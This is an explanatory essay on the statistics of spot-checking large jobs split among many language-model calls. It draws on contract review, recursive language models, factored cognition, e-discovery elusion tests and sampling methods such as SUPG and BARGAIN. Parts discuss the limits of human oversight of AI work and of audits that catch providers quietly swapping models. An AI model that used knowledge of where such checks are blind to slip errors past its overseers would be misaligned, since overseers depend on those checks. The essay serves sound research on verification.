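# Can random spot checks certify a large task split among many AI calls?

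## What is being checked when a large task is split among many model calls?

Language models now process collections of text that no person has time to read, such as a company's contracts or a hospital's patient notes. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so software splits the job into thousands of small requests and combines the results. To decide whether to trust the combined result, people usually do a spot check, in which a person picks some of the requests at random from the finished run and marks the model's answer to each as right or wrong.

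Several AI safety proposals for overseeing AI systems more capable than people also rely on people judging small pieces of the work, because the whole is too big or too hard for anyone to judge. Such checks certify a run if they support a stated claim about it with a known, small chance of accepting the claim when it is false. Whether they can do this depends first on what the run consists of and which claim is being checked.

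### A hundred thousand contracts

Suppose the buyer of a company with 100,000 contracts wants to know how many contain a change-of-control clause, which lets the other party end the contract if the company changes owners, and how much money those contracts involve. Software sends each contract to a language model with the same instruction to report whether the clause is present and, if so, how much money the contract involves. A call is one request to a model, including its input and output. These 100,000 calls are leaf calls, because their input is original material.

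The leaf outputs then go, 50 at a time, into merge calls, which combine the outputs of other calls. The first round takes 2,000 merge calls, each producing a partial count and a partial total. A second round turns those 2,000 results into 40, and one last merge call turns the 40 into the answer. That makes 100,000 + 2,000 + 40 + 1 = 102,041 calls. The buyer's lawyers have time to check 300 of them, about 0.3 per cent.

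Ordinary code adds numbers more reliably than a language model does, so it is the better choice for a plain total. A model is useful for merging when the outputs contain things that code cannot add, such as "twice the annual fee" or a note that one contract replaces another, and commercial systems do merge this way. *Cortex AISQL* (Liskowski, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the data company Snowflake runs for its customers. Its summarising function collects rows of text until a batch is full, and an "extract" call then pulls out the key information. When the extracts grow too long, a "combine" call merges them and drops extraneous detail, and anything it drops never reaches the later calls. This repeats until one condensed text remains, and a final call writes the summary from that text.

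Database researchers call the building blocks semantic operators. These are database-style operations, such as filter, extract or summarise, that a user describes in ordinary language and model calls carry out. *Semantic Operators* (2024) gave them a formal definition and an open-source implementation, LOTUS. A semantic filter in its basic form makes one call per row. A semantic join, which matches the rows of two tables, makes one call per pair, so matching the 100,000 contracts against a list of 1,000 subsidiaries would take 100 million calls without shortcuts. Aggregation is the merge tree of the contract example, and it assumes that the result does not depend on the order or grouping of the inputs. That is true of addition, but the answer to "Which of these risks should worry us most?" may well depend on both, and LOTUS lets programmers control the grouping for such cases.

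### When a model chooses the split

In the contract run a programmer fixed the tree in advance, whereas Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model choose it. Their system stores the long input as a variable in a programming environment. The root model, which handles the user's question, receives only a few facts about the input, such as its length and opening words. It writes code that inspects the input, cuts it into slices and launches a fresh model call on each slice, using a loop if the job needs thousands of calls. The root model then receives a shortened record of what the code printed and writes more code, repeating this cycle until the code sets a variable that holds the final answer. At a recursion depth of 1 the launched calls are ordinary model calls, and at depth 2 they can also write code and launch calls of their own.

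Two of the tests resemble the contract job. In OOLONG, the system must label almost every entry in a long list and then count or compare the labels. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find all the pairs of entries that meet a condition, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. OOLONG-Pairs is scored by F1, which combines recall (the share of the correct pairs that the system finds) with precision (the share of the reported pairs that are correct). One series of runs used GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the sub-calls, and a second used the open model Qwen3-Coder.

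| Set-up | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, no sub-calls (depth 0) | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

On the pairs test, GPT-5 went from almost nothing to 58.0 at depth 1, although code without sub-calls had already reached 43.9. On OOLONG, code alone lowered GPT-5's score, and the gain came from the sub-calls. Beyond depth 1, GPT-5's scores held steady or rose, while Qwen3-Coder's fell on both tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors, which can occur in every sub-call that writes its own code. The tests are small (50 tasks and 20 queries), and a score in the fifties is too low for reliable contract review.

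Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reran part of the work with two other open models and found that depth 2 never improved accuracy. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 42.1 at depth 1 to 33.7 at depth 2. On a simple search for one item hidden in a long text, it scored 100 with no recursion, 85 at depth 1 and 70 at depth 2, while the average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. In one failure, the question was about "magic numbers" in the supplied text, but the system returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which came from the model's training.

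The accuracy figures are weak evidence because each condition had a single run of 20 questions. The drop on OOLONG amounts to fewer than two questions. DeepSeek scored 0 without recursion, but Wang's debugging notes record that it had found the answers and written them in the wrong format, so its higher score at depth 1 doesn't show that recursion helped it find them. The evidence for the slowdown is stronger. Together with the GPT-5 columns above, these results most likely mean that deeper recursion helps models that write clean code and hurts the others. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect gains from depth by proving that recursion to a fixed, shallow depth adds no power over a single model that summarises as it goes. It also warns that a mistake in a subtask can carry through to the final answer.

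Models do worse on some tasks when the work is split, at any depth. In *DAR* (2026), a study of reasoning about what rules require, GPT-5.1 scored 0.863 on one task with a direct prompt but 0.125 with a recursive set-up. Results also depend on what the sub-workers can do. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) made each sub-worker a full agent with files and tools, and GPT-5 scored 81.36 per cent on a larger OOLONG set, compared with 71.75 per cent for an ordinary coding agent.

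Ordinary users can already use products in which a model decides how to split a task. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes one where the model writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of agents in parallel and gathers their results into one answer. This gives whoever checks the run an additional call to check, the root model's, which differs from the rest because its plan determines what every leaf call has to answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the first attempt at a split mattered for overall performance, even though the system often recovered from a bad one.

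### The same tree as a plan for oversight

The idea of splitting thought into small pieces is older than these systems. In *Factored Cognition*, the non-profit research group Ought asks whether people can solve hard problems through many small and mostly independent tasks, each done by a worker who sees little of the whole. In its thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate to 100 fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If each copy then gets 100 assistants with the same time limit, the total is 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of work.

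Iterated amplification turns this into a way to train AI. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) have a person break a question into subquestions, pass these to copies of a model, and combine their replies into an answer. The model then learns to reproduce such answers, and the process repeats. From the start, they had in mind documents too long for the person to read. The person instead looks at small parts as needed, in the hope that the question breaks down into ones that "depend on only isolated facts from the context".

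A question about isolated facts in a long document is effectively a leaf call. In the contract run, factored cognition and amplification, workers at the bottom handle the source material, workers above them handle only the results passed up to them, and nobody reads everything. One difference is that all the leaf calls in the contract run get the same instruction, while in the oversight proposals much of the difficulty is in choosing the subquestions. The contract run is therefore the easier case, and if 300 checks cannot certify it, they are unlikely to certify a tree with a different question at every branch.

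Keeping each worker's view narrow can improve accuracy as well as reduce cost. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared models that reason in one long text with models that solve each subproblem in a separate context and pass back only the answer. The two performed about equally well on problems like those in training. On longer problems, the accuracy of the single-text models collapsed because they had learned shortcuts from text outside the subproblem, while the isolated models stayed accurate. But isolation can reduce accuracy when facts in different documents bear on one another. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), a recursive language model answered 56 per cent of questions about several documents correctly, and 64 per cent once its workers could share notes. Isolation also makes checking harder,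 because a merge call receives a wrong leaf output in the same form as a right one, without the contract that would expose the error.

### Three claims about one run

Suppose the lawyers examine their 300 calls and are satisfied. They might then tell the buyer any of three things.

The most modest of the three claims is a rate claim, for instance that at most 1 per cent of the calls are wrong. A no-bad-call claim is that no call in the run contains a given kind of serious error, such as missing a clause in a contract worth more than $10 million. The answer claim is that the final output is right, meaning that the buyer has the correct count and total, within the margin the two sides agreed on.

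The rate claim can hold while the other two fail. Suppose 500 of the 102,041 calls are wrong, just under half a per cent. If one of them is a leaf call that missed the clause in a supply contract worth $400 million, the run contains the kind of error the buyer feared, and the total is $400 million short unless another mistake offsets it.

The answer can be wrong even if the no-bad-call claim is true. Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 documents are amendments that restate an earlier contract in full, including its clause and its sum. Each leaf call reports its own document correctly, and each merge call adds correctly. But because most amendments are in different batches from their originals, and the merge calls pass up only counts and totals, the final figure counts up to 3,000 deals twice. A lawyer could examine all 102,041 calls individually and find no mistakes.

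The answer claim does not imply the other claims. If the buyer had asked only whether more than $1 billion is at stake, and the true figure were $6 billion, the run could miss hundreds of clauses and still give the right answer. The absence of serious errors also doesn't limit the rate of small ones, since a run that misses no clause above $10 million may still make trivial errors in a tenth of its calls. The buyer cares about the answer, but a spot check directly measures only the error rate, and any step from that rate to the other claims needs its own argument.

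### What counts as an error, and who decides

Even the rate claim means little until someone defines a wrong call. For a leaf call, the lawyers need to decide beforehand whether a sum that is off by one per cent counts as an error, and whether a missed clause counts the same as an invented one. The second choice matters a lot when clauses are rare. If 2,000 of the 100,000 contracts contain the clause, a model that always answered "no clause" would be right on 98 per cent of the leaf calls but would miss every clause, giving it a recall of zero.

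A merge call that correctly adds up 50 leaf outputs still produces a false total if one of those outputs is false. If the lawyers mark the merge wrong for that, one leaf mistake counts four times, once at the leaf and once in each of the three merges above it. The workable standard is to judge each call by its own input and instruction. A person can then check a merge call without reading the 50 contracts beneath it. Under this standard, however, a fault in the plan, like the double-counted amendments, does not count as an error in any call.

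A call counts as right or wrong by comparison with a reference judgement. In the contract example, this comes from a lawyer who reads the document. In database research it usually comes from a stronger model, the "oracle", so any guarantee is relative to that model's answers. *Semantic Operators* defines the correct behaviour of each operator by a "gold algorithm", a thorough and expensive procedure that may in practice use the strongest model available. A cheaper method must meet an accuracy target relative to that procedure with a stated probability; the default settings in the LOTUS experiments were a target of 0.9 and a failure probability of 0.2. Similarly, Liskowski and colleagues report speed-ups of two to six times at 90 to 95 per cent of the oracle model's quality.

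Suppose that in the contract run the strong model would find 1,800 of the 2,000 clauses and invent none. A cheap method that finds exactly 90 per cent of those 1,800 meets its target with 1,620 clauses. If it finds none that the strong model missed, its true recall is 81 per cent. Contracts on which both models fail count as agreement. *PROBE* (2026) separates agreement with the model from correctness. It does not assume that the model's labels are true, and it measures the quality of results against separate benchmark labels.

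Lawyers are also an imperfect standard. Two of them may disagree over whether a clause requiring consent before the contract can pass to a new owner counts as a change-of-control clause. When errors are rare, the checker's mistakes can outnumber the model's. A lawyer who misjudges one call in a hundred will give about three wrong verdicts in a sample of 300 calls. If the model gets one call in a thousand wrong, the same sample will contain an average of 0.3 model errors.

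## How many random checks does it take to show that errors are rare?

Suppose the lawyers draw all 300 of their checks at random from the 100,000 leaf calls, never misjudge a call, and find no errors. What the buyer can conclude depends on how likely a bad run would be to pass the same checks. If a share p of the leaf calls is wrong, one random call is right with probability 1 − p, and n random calls are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 1 per cent, 300 checks find no errors with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the probability is 74 per cent.

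### The rule of three

Statisticians also run this calculation backwards to find the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5 per cent chance. They then rule out every higher rate with 95 per cent confidence. For an error rate p and n checks, they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, which is why this is called the "rule of three".

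The Canadian statistician Hanley stated the rule for patients in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* repeats it for surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe. For 300 clean checks, the rule puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1 per cent. The exact figure is 0.99 per cent, so nearly 1,000 of the 100,000 contracts could still be wrong.

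The 95 per cent figure describes the procedure. If the lawyers accept only runs with 300 clean checks, a run with an error rate of 1 per cent or more has at most about a one-in-twenty chance of being accepted. That is enough to certify the rate claim, but it doesn't mean this run has a 95 per cent chance of having an error rate below 1 per cent. To say that, the lawyers would need a prior, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible error rates before anyone has checked a call.

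In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend a prior based on real knowledge, which here might be the model's record on last year's contracts. Priors designed to be neutral can give conflicting estimates when the checks find no errors. After 300 clean checks, a prior that treats all error rates as equally likely gives an estimate of about 330 wrong contracts in the run. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral prior, gives about half that.

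Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious upper bound can backfire in later calculations. Suppose the buyer is choosing between two systems. One has 300 clean checks and a bound of 1 per cent, and the other has 15 errors in 3,000 checks and a bound of about 0.8 per cent. A buyer who picks the system with the smaller upper bound gets the one with 15 known errors, mainly because it was checked more.

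Requiring a sample with no errors also rejects many good runs. A run with an error rate of 0.5 per cent meets the claim that at most 1 per cent of calls are wrong, yet 300 checks will find at least one error 78 per cent of the time. One error in 300 raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6 per cent, and two errors raise it to about 2.1 per cent. To tolerate one error and still support the 1 per cent claim, the lawyers need 473 checks, and to tolerate two they need 628. They must choose the number of checks and the number of errors they will tolerate before they start checking.

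They also can't keep trying until a sample comes back clean. Suppose they find an error, change the instruction, rerun the job and draw a new sample of 300. If every version has an error rate of 1 per cent, ten attempts give a 40 per cent chance of at least one clean sample.

### When the size of the run matters

The formula does not depend on the total number of contracts, 100,000. The size of the run matters only slightly for a rate claim. The lawyers never check the same call twice, which makes each check a little more informative in a small run. Size matters far more for the claim that no call is seriously wrong. If exactly one of N calls is bad, a random sample of n calls includes it with probability n/N.

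| Calls in the run | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing an error if 1% of calls are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing the only bad call | Chance that 300 checks include the only bad call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 950 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 294 | 9,500 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 298 | 95,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 950,000 | 0.03% |

The $400 million supply contract is one leaf call among 100,000, so 300 random checks have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. If the run contains ten such errors, the chance of seeing at least one is 3 per cent, and with a hundred it is 26 per cent. The chance reaches 95 per cent only when there are about a thousand errors, a rate of 1 per cent.

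This is why a team can honestly report a well-designed spot check and still have almost no evidence about the error it fears most. Doubling the sample to 600 would halve the bound on the error rate but raise the chance of finding the single bad contract only from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent.

These figures also assume that each check is a separate random draw. If the lawyers instead pull whole batches of similar contracts, which is easier to organise, the 300 checks can provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of separate draws.

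### Checkers who miss errors

So far we have assumed that the lawyers catch every error in the work they check. Suppose instead that they catch each error with probability d. A random check then finds an error with probability p × d, and n checks all come back clean with probability (1 − pd)^n. The upper bound on the error rate becomes about 3/(nd), so a checker who catches half the errors has to make twice as many checks to get the same bound.

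*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a very weak detector. It studies companies that sell access to a language model and might secretly run a cheaper model, use less precise arithmetic than advertised, or bill for more text than the model produced. An auditor sends random requests that look like any other customer's, and the provider must supply a cryptographic proof about how it computed each reply. The proof concerns how far the provider's scores for the possible next pieces of text are from those the advertised model would compute at full precision. Ordinary rounding on graphics chips also produces small differences, so a single reply may not reveal much.

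In the example, the provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests, and an audit detects only 1 per cent of the cheating it checks, with no false alarms. Each audit therefore has a 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, chance of catching the provider. A 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once takes log 0.05 / log 0.999, or about 3,000 audits. With a perfect detector it would take 29. This number doesn't grow with the number of requests, so for a service that handles billions a day, the computation needed for the proofs is negligible.

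The 10 per cent figure assumes that a provider cheats to save money. Rare cheating would save little, so Guo and colleagues can ignore it. But a model doesn't misread a contract to save money, so its mistakes may be rare, and even one could be serious. The audits also don't check whether answers are correct, which the buyer cares about. A provider that passes has probably run the advertised model in the advertised way, but that model can still give wrong answers.

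Human checkers miss many errors. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite their own earlier study of people reviewing documents for lawsuits. The reviewers found between 25 and 80 per cent of the relevant documents, with an average of 59 per cent. In another study they cite, the average was 50 per cent. If the lawyers checking the contract run recognised 59 per cent of the missed clauses put in front of them, 300 clean checks would support an upper bound of 1.7 per cent on the error rate instead of 1 per cent.

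A lawyer with one contract and one precise question probably catches a larger share of errors than a reviewer partway through a large set of emails. The average detection rate can still mislead, because the clauses a lawyer misses may well be the same oddly worded ones the model missed. If the lawyers never recognise a certain wording, d is zero for that kind of error, and extra checks by the same people will not find it.

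False alarms are easier to deal with than missed errors. If a lawyer wrongly flags three of the 300 calls, a colleague can reread those three in an hour, but finding the errors the lawyer missed means rereading the other 297.

### The pile of rejected contracts

Every missed clause is in a contract that the run marked "no clause", so it seems sensible to check those contracts. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 contracts contain the clause, half as many as in the earlier example, and that the run correctly finds 700 and flags nothing else. The other 99,300 contracts, the rejected pile, include the 300 it missed. The error rate over all the leaf calls is 0.3 per cent, well within the 1 per cent claim, but recall is 70 per cent.

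The lawyers use all 300 checks on the rejected pile. About 0.3 per cent of the pile is wrong, so the probability that they find no errors is (1 − 300/99,300)^300, or 40 per cent, even though the pile contains nearly a third of the clauses.

By the rule of three, a clean sample shows only that the run missed clauses in at most 987 contracts, just under 1 per cent of the pile. Since the run found 700, that guarantees a recall of only 41 per cent. To show that recall is at least 90 per cent, the lawyers would have to rule out 78 or more missed clauses, which would take about 3,700 clean checks. Even a very good run would often fail this test. If only 30 clauses were missing, for a recall of 96 per cent, all 3,700 checks would come back clean only about a third of the time.

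Litigation lawyers call this procedure the elusion test. A party to a lawsuit has to hand over the relevant documents it holds, and it uses software or keyword searches to avoid reading everything. Reviewers then sample the discarded documents (the "null set") to estimate how many relevant ones eluded the search. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) lists two federal decisions from Illinois, in 2018 and 2023, that describe the test as a way to validate a review. Three of the paper's five authors work for Relativity, which sells software for such reviews.

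*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, published by the specialists' association ACEDS, gives an example from technology-assisted review (TAR). A team has found 4,000 relevant documents and samples 1,078 from a discard pile of about 100,000. Three of the 1,078 are relevant. The 95 per cent interval for the pile runs from 0.06 to 0.81 per cent, which means 60 to 810 missed documents and a recall between 83 and 99 per cent. ACEDS considers that adequate for defending the review in court, which seems reasonable when the team has found 4,000 documents. But whether a low elusion rate (the share of the discard pile that is relevant) implies high recall depends on how many documents were found. If the team had found only 400, the same sample would put recall between 33 and 87 per cent.

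Another article on the association's site, *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, objects that sampling the discard pile alone can overestimate recall. The calculation counts every document that reviewers marked as relevant, though some may have been marked wrongly. It also leaves out relevant documents that the software selected but a reviewer rejected, because those never enter the discard pile. The article recommends sampling the documents reviewers accepted and the ones they rejected, as well as the discard pile.

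The second kind of loss can be large. Grossman and Cormack point out that if the software picks out 70 per cent of the relevant documents and the reviewers recognise 70 per cent of those, the whole process finds 49 per cent. In the contract run, a merge call that drops a correct leaf output is like a reviewer who misses a relevant document, and a sample of rejected contracts would not show the error.

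People who trust their impressions instead of sampling do much worse. In a 1985 study that Grossman and Cormack describe, lawyers and paralegals searched a document collection about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant material. On average they had found 20 per cent. Their results looked good because 79 per cent of the documents they retrieved were relevant, but those documents gave no sign of the relevant ones they had missed.

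Legal teams must also decide when to stop reviewing if their software learns as they work and chooses each new batch of documents. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) report that most stopping rules for this kind of review have no valid statistical guarantee, and they derive rules based on random samples that do. They also find that overshooting the recall target is a major source of extra cost, though earlier evaluations had treated it as harmless or even desirable.

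Measuring recall directly requires a random sample of contracts that contain the clause. If the run found every one of 29 such contracts, that would support a recall of at least 90 per cent, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. But only one contract in a hundred has the clause, so finding 29 by random draws means reading about 2,900.

### Using the model's scores to choose the sample

A model can usually give a confidence score with each answer, and the scores show where clauses are likely to be. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020) used this idea in a method called SUPG, before language models were commonly used for such work. In one of its cases, biologists had about nine months of video of flowering bushes and wanted to find at least 90 per cent of the frames that contained hummingbirds. Hummingbirds appeared in fewer than one frame in a thousand.

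SUPG runs a cheap model, the proxy, over every record to get a score between 0 and 1. A more expensive oracle, which can be a person or a stronger model, then judges a fixed number of records, and SUPG uses those judgements to choose a cut-off score. The user receives every record above the cut-off, plus any matches the oracle found below it. SUPG aims to meet a target for either recall or precision with a stated probability. Earlier systems picked the cut-off that appeared to meet the target on the sample. When the target was 90 per cent precision, they achieved less than 65 per cent in over half the runs.

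SUPG draws most of the sample with probability proportional to the square root of the proxy score. Suppose 1,000 contracts score 0.81 and the other 99,000 score 0.01. The square roots are 0.9 and 0.1, so each high-scoring contract is nine times as likely to be drawn as a low-scoring one. Sampling by the raw score would make it 81 times as likely, which would rely too heavily on the proxy if its scores were overconfident. As a further precaution, SUPG draws a tenth of the sample uniformly from all the contracts. In this example, 300 checks would include about 23 high-scoring contracts, compared with 3 in a plain random sample.

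A correction then removes the bias in the draw by weighting each verdict by its chance of being drawn under even sampling, divided by its chance under the actual scheme. A clause in a high-scoring contract counts as 0.13 and one in a low-scoring contract as 1.07, about eight times as much. The estimate of recall can therefore change a lot depending on whether the sample includes one or two clauses from low-scoring contracts.

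SUPG accounts for chance using the central limit theorem, under which averages follow a bell curve more closely as samples grow. Kang and colleagues found this accurate enough in their tests with more than 100 samples, but it can fail badly when positives are rare. The method estimates uncertainty from the variation within the sample, and the lawyers' 300 clean checks, for example, show no variation. The bell-curve formula therefore gives an upper bound of zero errors, while the rule of three gives 1 per cent.

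Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, replace the approximation with bounds that hold at any sample size. Their method, BARGAIN, can control precision or recall, as SUPG does, and also "accuracy", which they define as the share of records on which the output matches the oracle's. In their tests on language models, the oracle was GPT-4o and the proxy was the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, so the guarantee is about agreement with GPT-4o, even where GPT-4o is wrong.

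Some bounds hold at any sample size, but the simple ones need more data than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, the textbook choice, allows for the worst possible variation. With a 5 per cent failure probability and 300 checks that find no errors, it can only show that the error rate is below 7 per cent. If the user tries 20 cut-offs and wants protection against a false pass on any of them, the usual remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among the 20, which raises the bound to 10 per cent.

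BARGAIN avoids both losses. To control accuracy, it starts with the records where the proxy is most confident, draws some at random and compares the proxy's answers with the oracle's. A running score rises with each match and falls with each mismatch, by an amount that depends on how much the results have varied so far. The cut-off passes if the score reaches a set level, which is unlikely ever to happen when the true accuracy is below target. This protection holds however often the program checks the score, so unlike the lawyers with their repeated batches of 300, it can safely keep sampling until the result is clear. The program then tries the next cut-off down and stops at the first one it can't pass. It can go wrong only by passing the first bad cut-off it meets, so it doesn't need to split the failure probability 20 ways.

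One version of BARGAIN avoided 59 per cent of the oracle calls, at a target of 90 per cent agreement, when the task was to decide whether the court had reversed a lower court's ruling in each of 1,000 opinions. SUPG, which Zeighami and colleagues had adapted to the task, avoided 24 per cent.

In their comparison, SUPG also missed a 90 per cent recall target on OntoNotes, a set of texts in which about 2 per cent of the records are positive. They then altered ImageNet's validation set, which is 50,000 images set aside for testing models. About 50 of these were positive, and they relabelled 100 images with neighbouring scores as positive. When the proxy had scored those 100 images low, SUPG missed the target in more than 75 per cent of runs, against an allowed 10 per cent. The alteration was designed to make SUPG fail, but a hundred contracts with an unusual form of the clause would pose much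 the same problem if the proxy confidently rejected them all.

One version of BARGAIN samples evenly and makes no assumption about where the positives are. It met the target throughout, but its precision was lower as a result. On the unaltered ImageNet set, only 0.1 per cent of the images it returned were positive, the same share a user would get by returning all 50,000 images.

Zeighami and colleagues prove that a loss of this kind is unavoidable for any method that favours high-scoring records when it samples, returns everything above a cut-off, and guarantees a recall target of at least 50 per cent on every possible dataset. If a share q of the records is positive, the oracle judges k records, and the allowed failure probability is δ, the precision will be no better than about q with probability at least (1 − q)^k − δ. The term (1 − q)^k is again the chance that k random draws contain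 no positives.

The proof uses a second dataset, identical to the first except that the lowest-scoring records are all positive. A sample containing none of those records looks the same for both datasets. Given such a sample, a method that must succeed on either dataset has to return the low-scoring records too, and therefore nearly everything.

The buyer's outcome depends on how rare the clause is. If 100 of the 100,000 contracts have it, then with 300 checks and a 5 per cent failure probability, the expression is 0.999^300 − 0.05, or 0.69. At least 69 per cent of the time, a method with the full guarantee would give the lawyers a pile in which the clause is hardly more common than in the original collection. If 1,000 contracts have the clause, the expression falls to about zero, so the theorem no longer rules out a useful result, but it doesn't guarantee one.

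BARGAIN handles this by weakening the guarantee. The user can set a minimum density, 2 per cent in most of the experiments, and the recall target applies only to the range of scores where positives are at least that common. This worked well in the tests. On ImageNet, precision rose to 98 per cent and recall over the whole set still met the target, but on OntoNotes the method began to miss the target once the minimum reached 5 per cent. I would be wary of the weaker guarantee for the contract run, because it doesn't cover clauses scattered thinly among confidently rejected contracts.

 

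### An audit of 1,220 records

Few published audits of model output look like the textbook cases. A practical example comes from *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, July 2026), which examined how developers change published "skills" (packages of instructions for AI agents). Claude Opus 4.8 read 1,220 records of such changes, labeled each one with any of 46 patterns that applied, and rated its confidence in every label.

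Two of the authors then checked a random sample of 293 records. The number comes from Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size for estimating a percentage to within 5 points at 95 per cent confidence. For 100,000 records, the same formula gives 383. A margin of 5 points is suitable for estimating how common a pattern is, but it is far too wide to show that errors are rarer than one in a hundred.

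The auditors also checked all 35 records that had a low-confidence label. Ten were already in the random sample, so this added 25 records, for a total of 318. In the random sample, the auditors added 136 labels that the model had missed and removed 30 that it had wrongly assigned. In the 25 extra records, they added only 2 labels and removed 25. Low confidence was a good sign that a label was wrong, and the auditors removed 31 of the 38 low-confidence labels. But only assigned labels had confidence ratings, so the ratings could not identify missing labels, which the random sample showed were the more common error.

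Wu and colleagues estimated the model's precision at 95.9 per cent and its recall at 83.9 per cent, with an interval for recall of 81.2 to 86.2. They used only the random sample, because the extra records were chosen for their doubtful labels and would have distorted the estimates. They call the precision figure an upper bound, because the auditors worked from the model's own labels and may have been inclined to accept them. Working from those labels may also have led the auditors to overlook missing ones, in which case the true recall is lower too. In the final analysis, 849 of the 1,126 records kept the model's labels, and at 83.9 per cent recall, about one in six of the labels those records should have is missing.

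## What changes when many calls fail for the same reason?

Every leaf call in the contract run uses the same model and the same instruction, so mistakes can easily share a cause. If the instruction describes a change of control only as a sale of shares, the model may miss every clause that a merger would trigger. The model may also have its own weakness, such as overlooking clauses in footnotes. A thousand contracts may come from one template that hides the clause under the heading "Assignment". A model that misreads the template once will probably misread it a thousand times. If the lawyers misunderstood which clauses matter to the buyer, they wrote the wrong definition into the instruction and will mark the resulting wrong answers as right.

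Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would by chance. Correlated errors do not invalidate the formula (1 − p)^n if the lawyers draw single calls at random from a finished run. People often assume they do, because the formula multiplies probabilities as if the checks were independent.

### Why the bound on the error rate survives

Once the run is over, each output is fixed as right or wrong. If 1,000 of the 100,000 leaf calls are wrong, a random draw has a 1 per cent chance of picking a wrong one, whether the errors come from one template or from a thousand unrelated mistakes. The checks are independent because the lawyers use random numbers to choose them, so 300 clean checks support the same upper bound of 1 per cent in both cases.

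Economists routinely widen their margins of error when people in the same state or school resemble one another. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision should depend on how the sample was drawn and how the treatment was assigned. If neither was done by group, no correction is needed, even when it would change the result. They simulated a population of 10 million in 100 groups, where a treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They sampled about 100,000 individuals at random. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) was 0.100 with the usual correction for groups and 0.004 without it. Over 10,000 repetitions, the uncorrected figure gave accurate confidence intervals, while the corrected one made them far too wide.

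Correlated errors do cause trouble when the lawyers check whole batches, when they use one run to predict the next, and when they count on errors cancelling out.

### Thirty folders of ten

Suppose the lawyers make their 300 checks by pulling folders for 30 suppliers, each with ten contracts. Contracts from one supplier tend to be right or wrong together, so the tenth contract in a folder adds less information than the first.

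The loss depends on the batch size m and on r, the correlation between two verdicts in the same batch. The variance of a batch's error count is the sum of m terms for single calls and m(m − 1) terms for pairs, each r times as large as a single-call term. Dividing this sum by the variance for m unrelated calls gives the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the same formula for vets who test several animals from each herd.

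With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 checks are only as informative as 300/5.5, or about 55, independent random checks. If all 300 find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The bound also depends on how many errors a bad folder usually contains, and 5.5 per cent is close to the worst case for this correlation. If r were 1, each folder would be entirely right or entirely wrong, and the 300 checks would be equivalent to 30 independent ones.

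Larger batches give weaker evidence from the same number of checks. The lawyers might check all the inputs to six of the merge calls, which take 50 leaf outputs each. That is also 300 checks, but at the same correlation they give only about as much information as 12 independent checks, and finding no errors would only rule out error rates above roughly 25 per cent.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much grouping matters in three tests that Anthropic's models had taken. In DROP and RACE-H, several questions refer to the same passage, and in MGSM each math question appears in ten languages. The last two columns below follow from his figures if the groups are equal in size.

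| Test | Questions | Groups | Standard error with grouping ÷ without | Worth in separate questions | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 | 0.1 |

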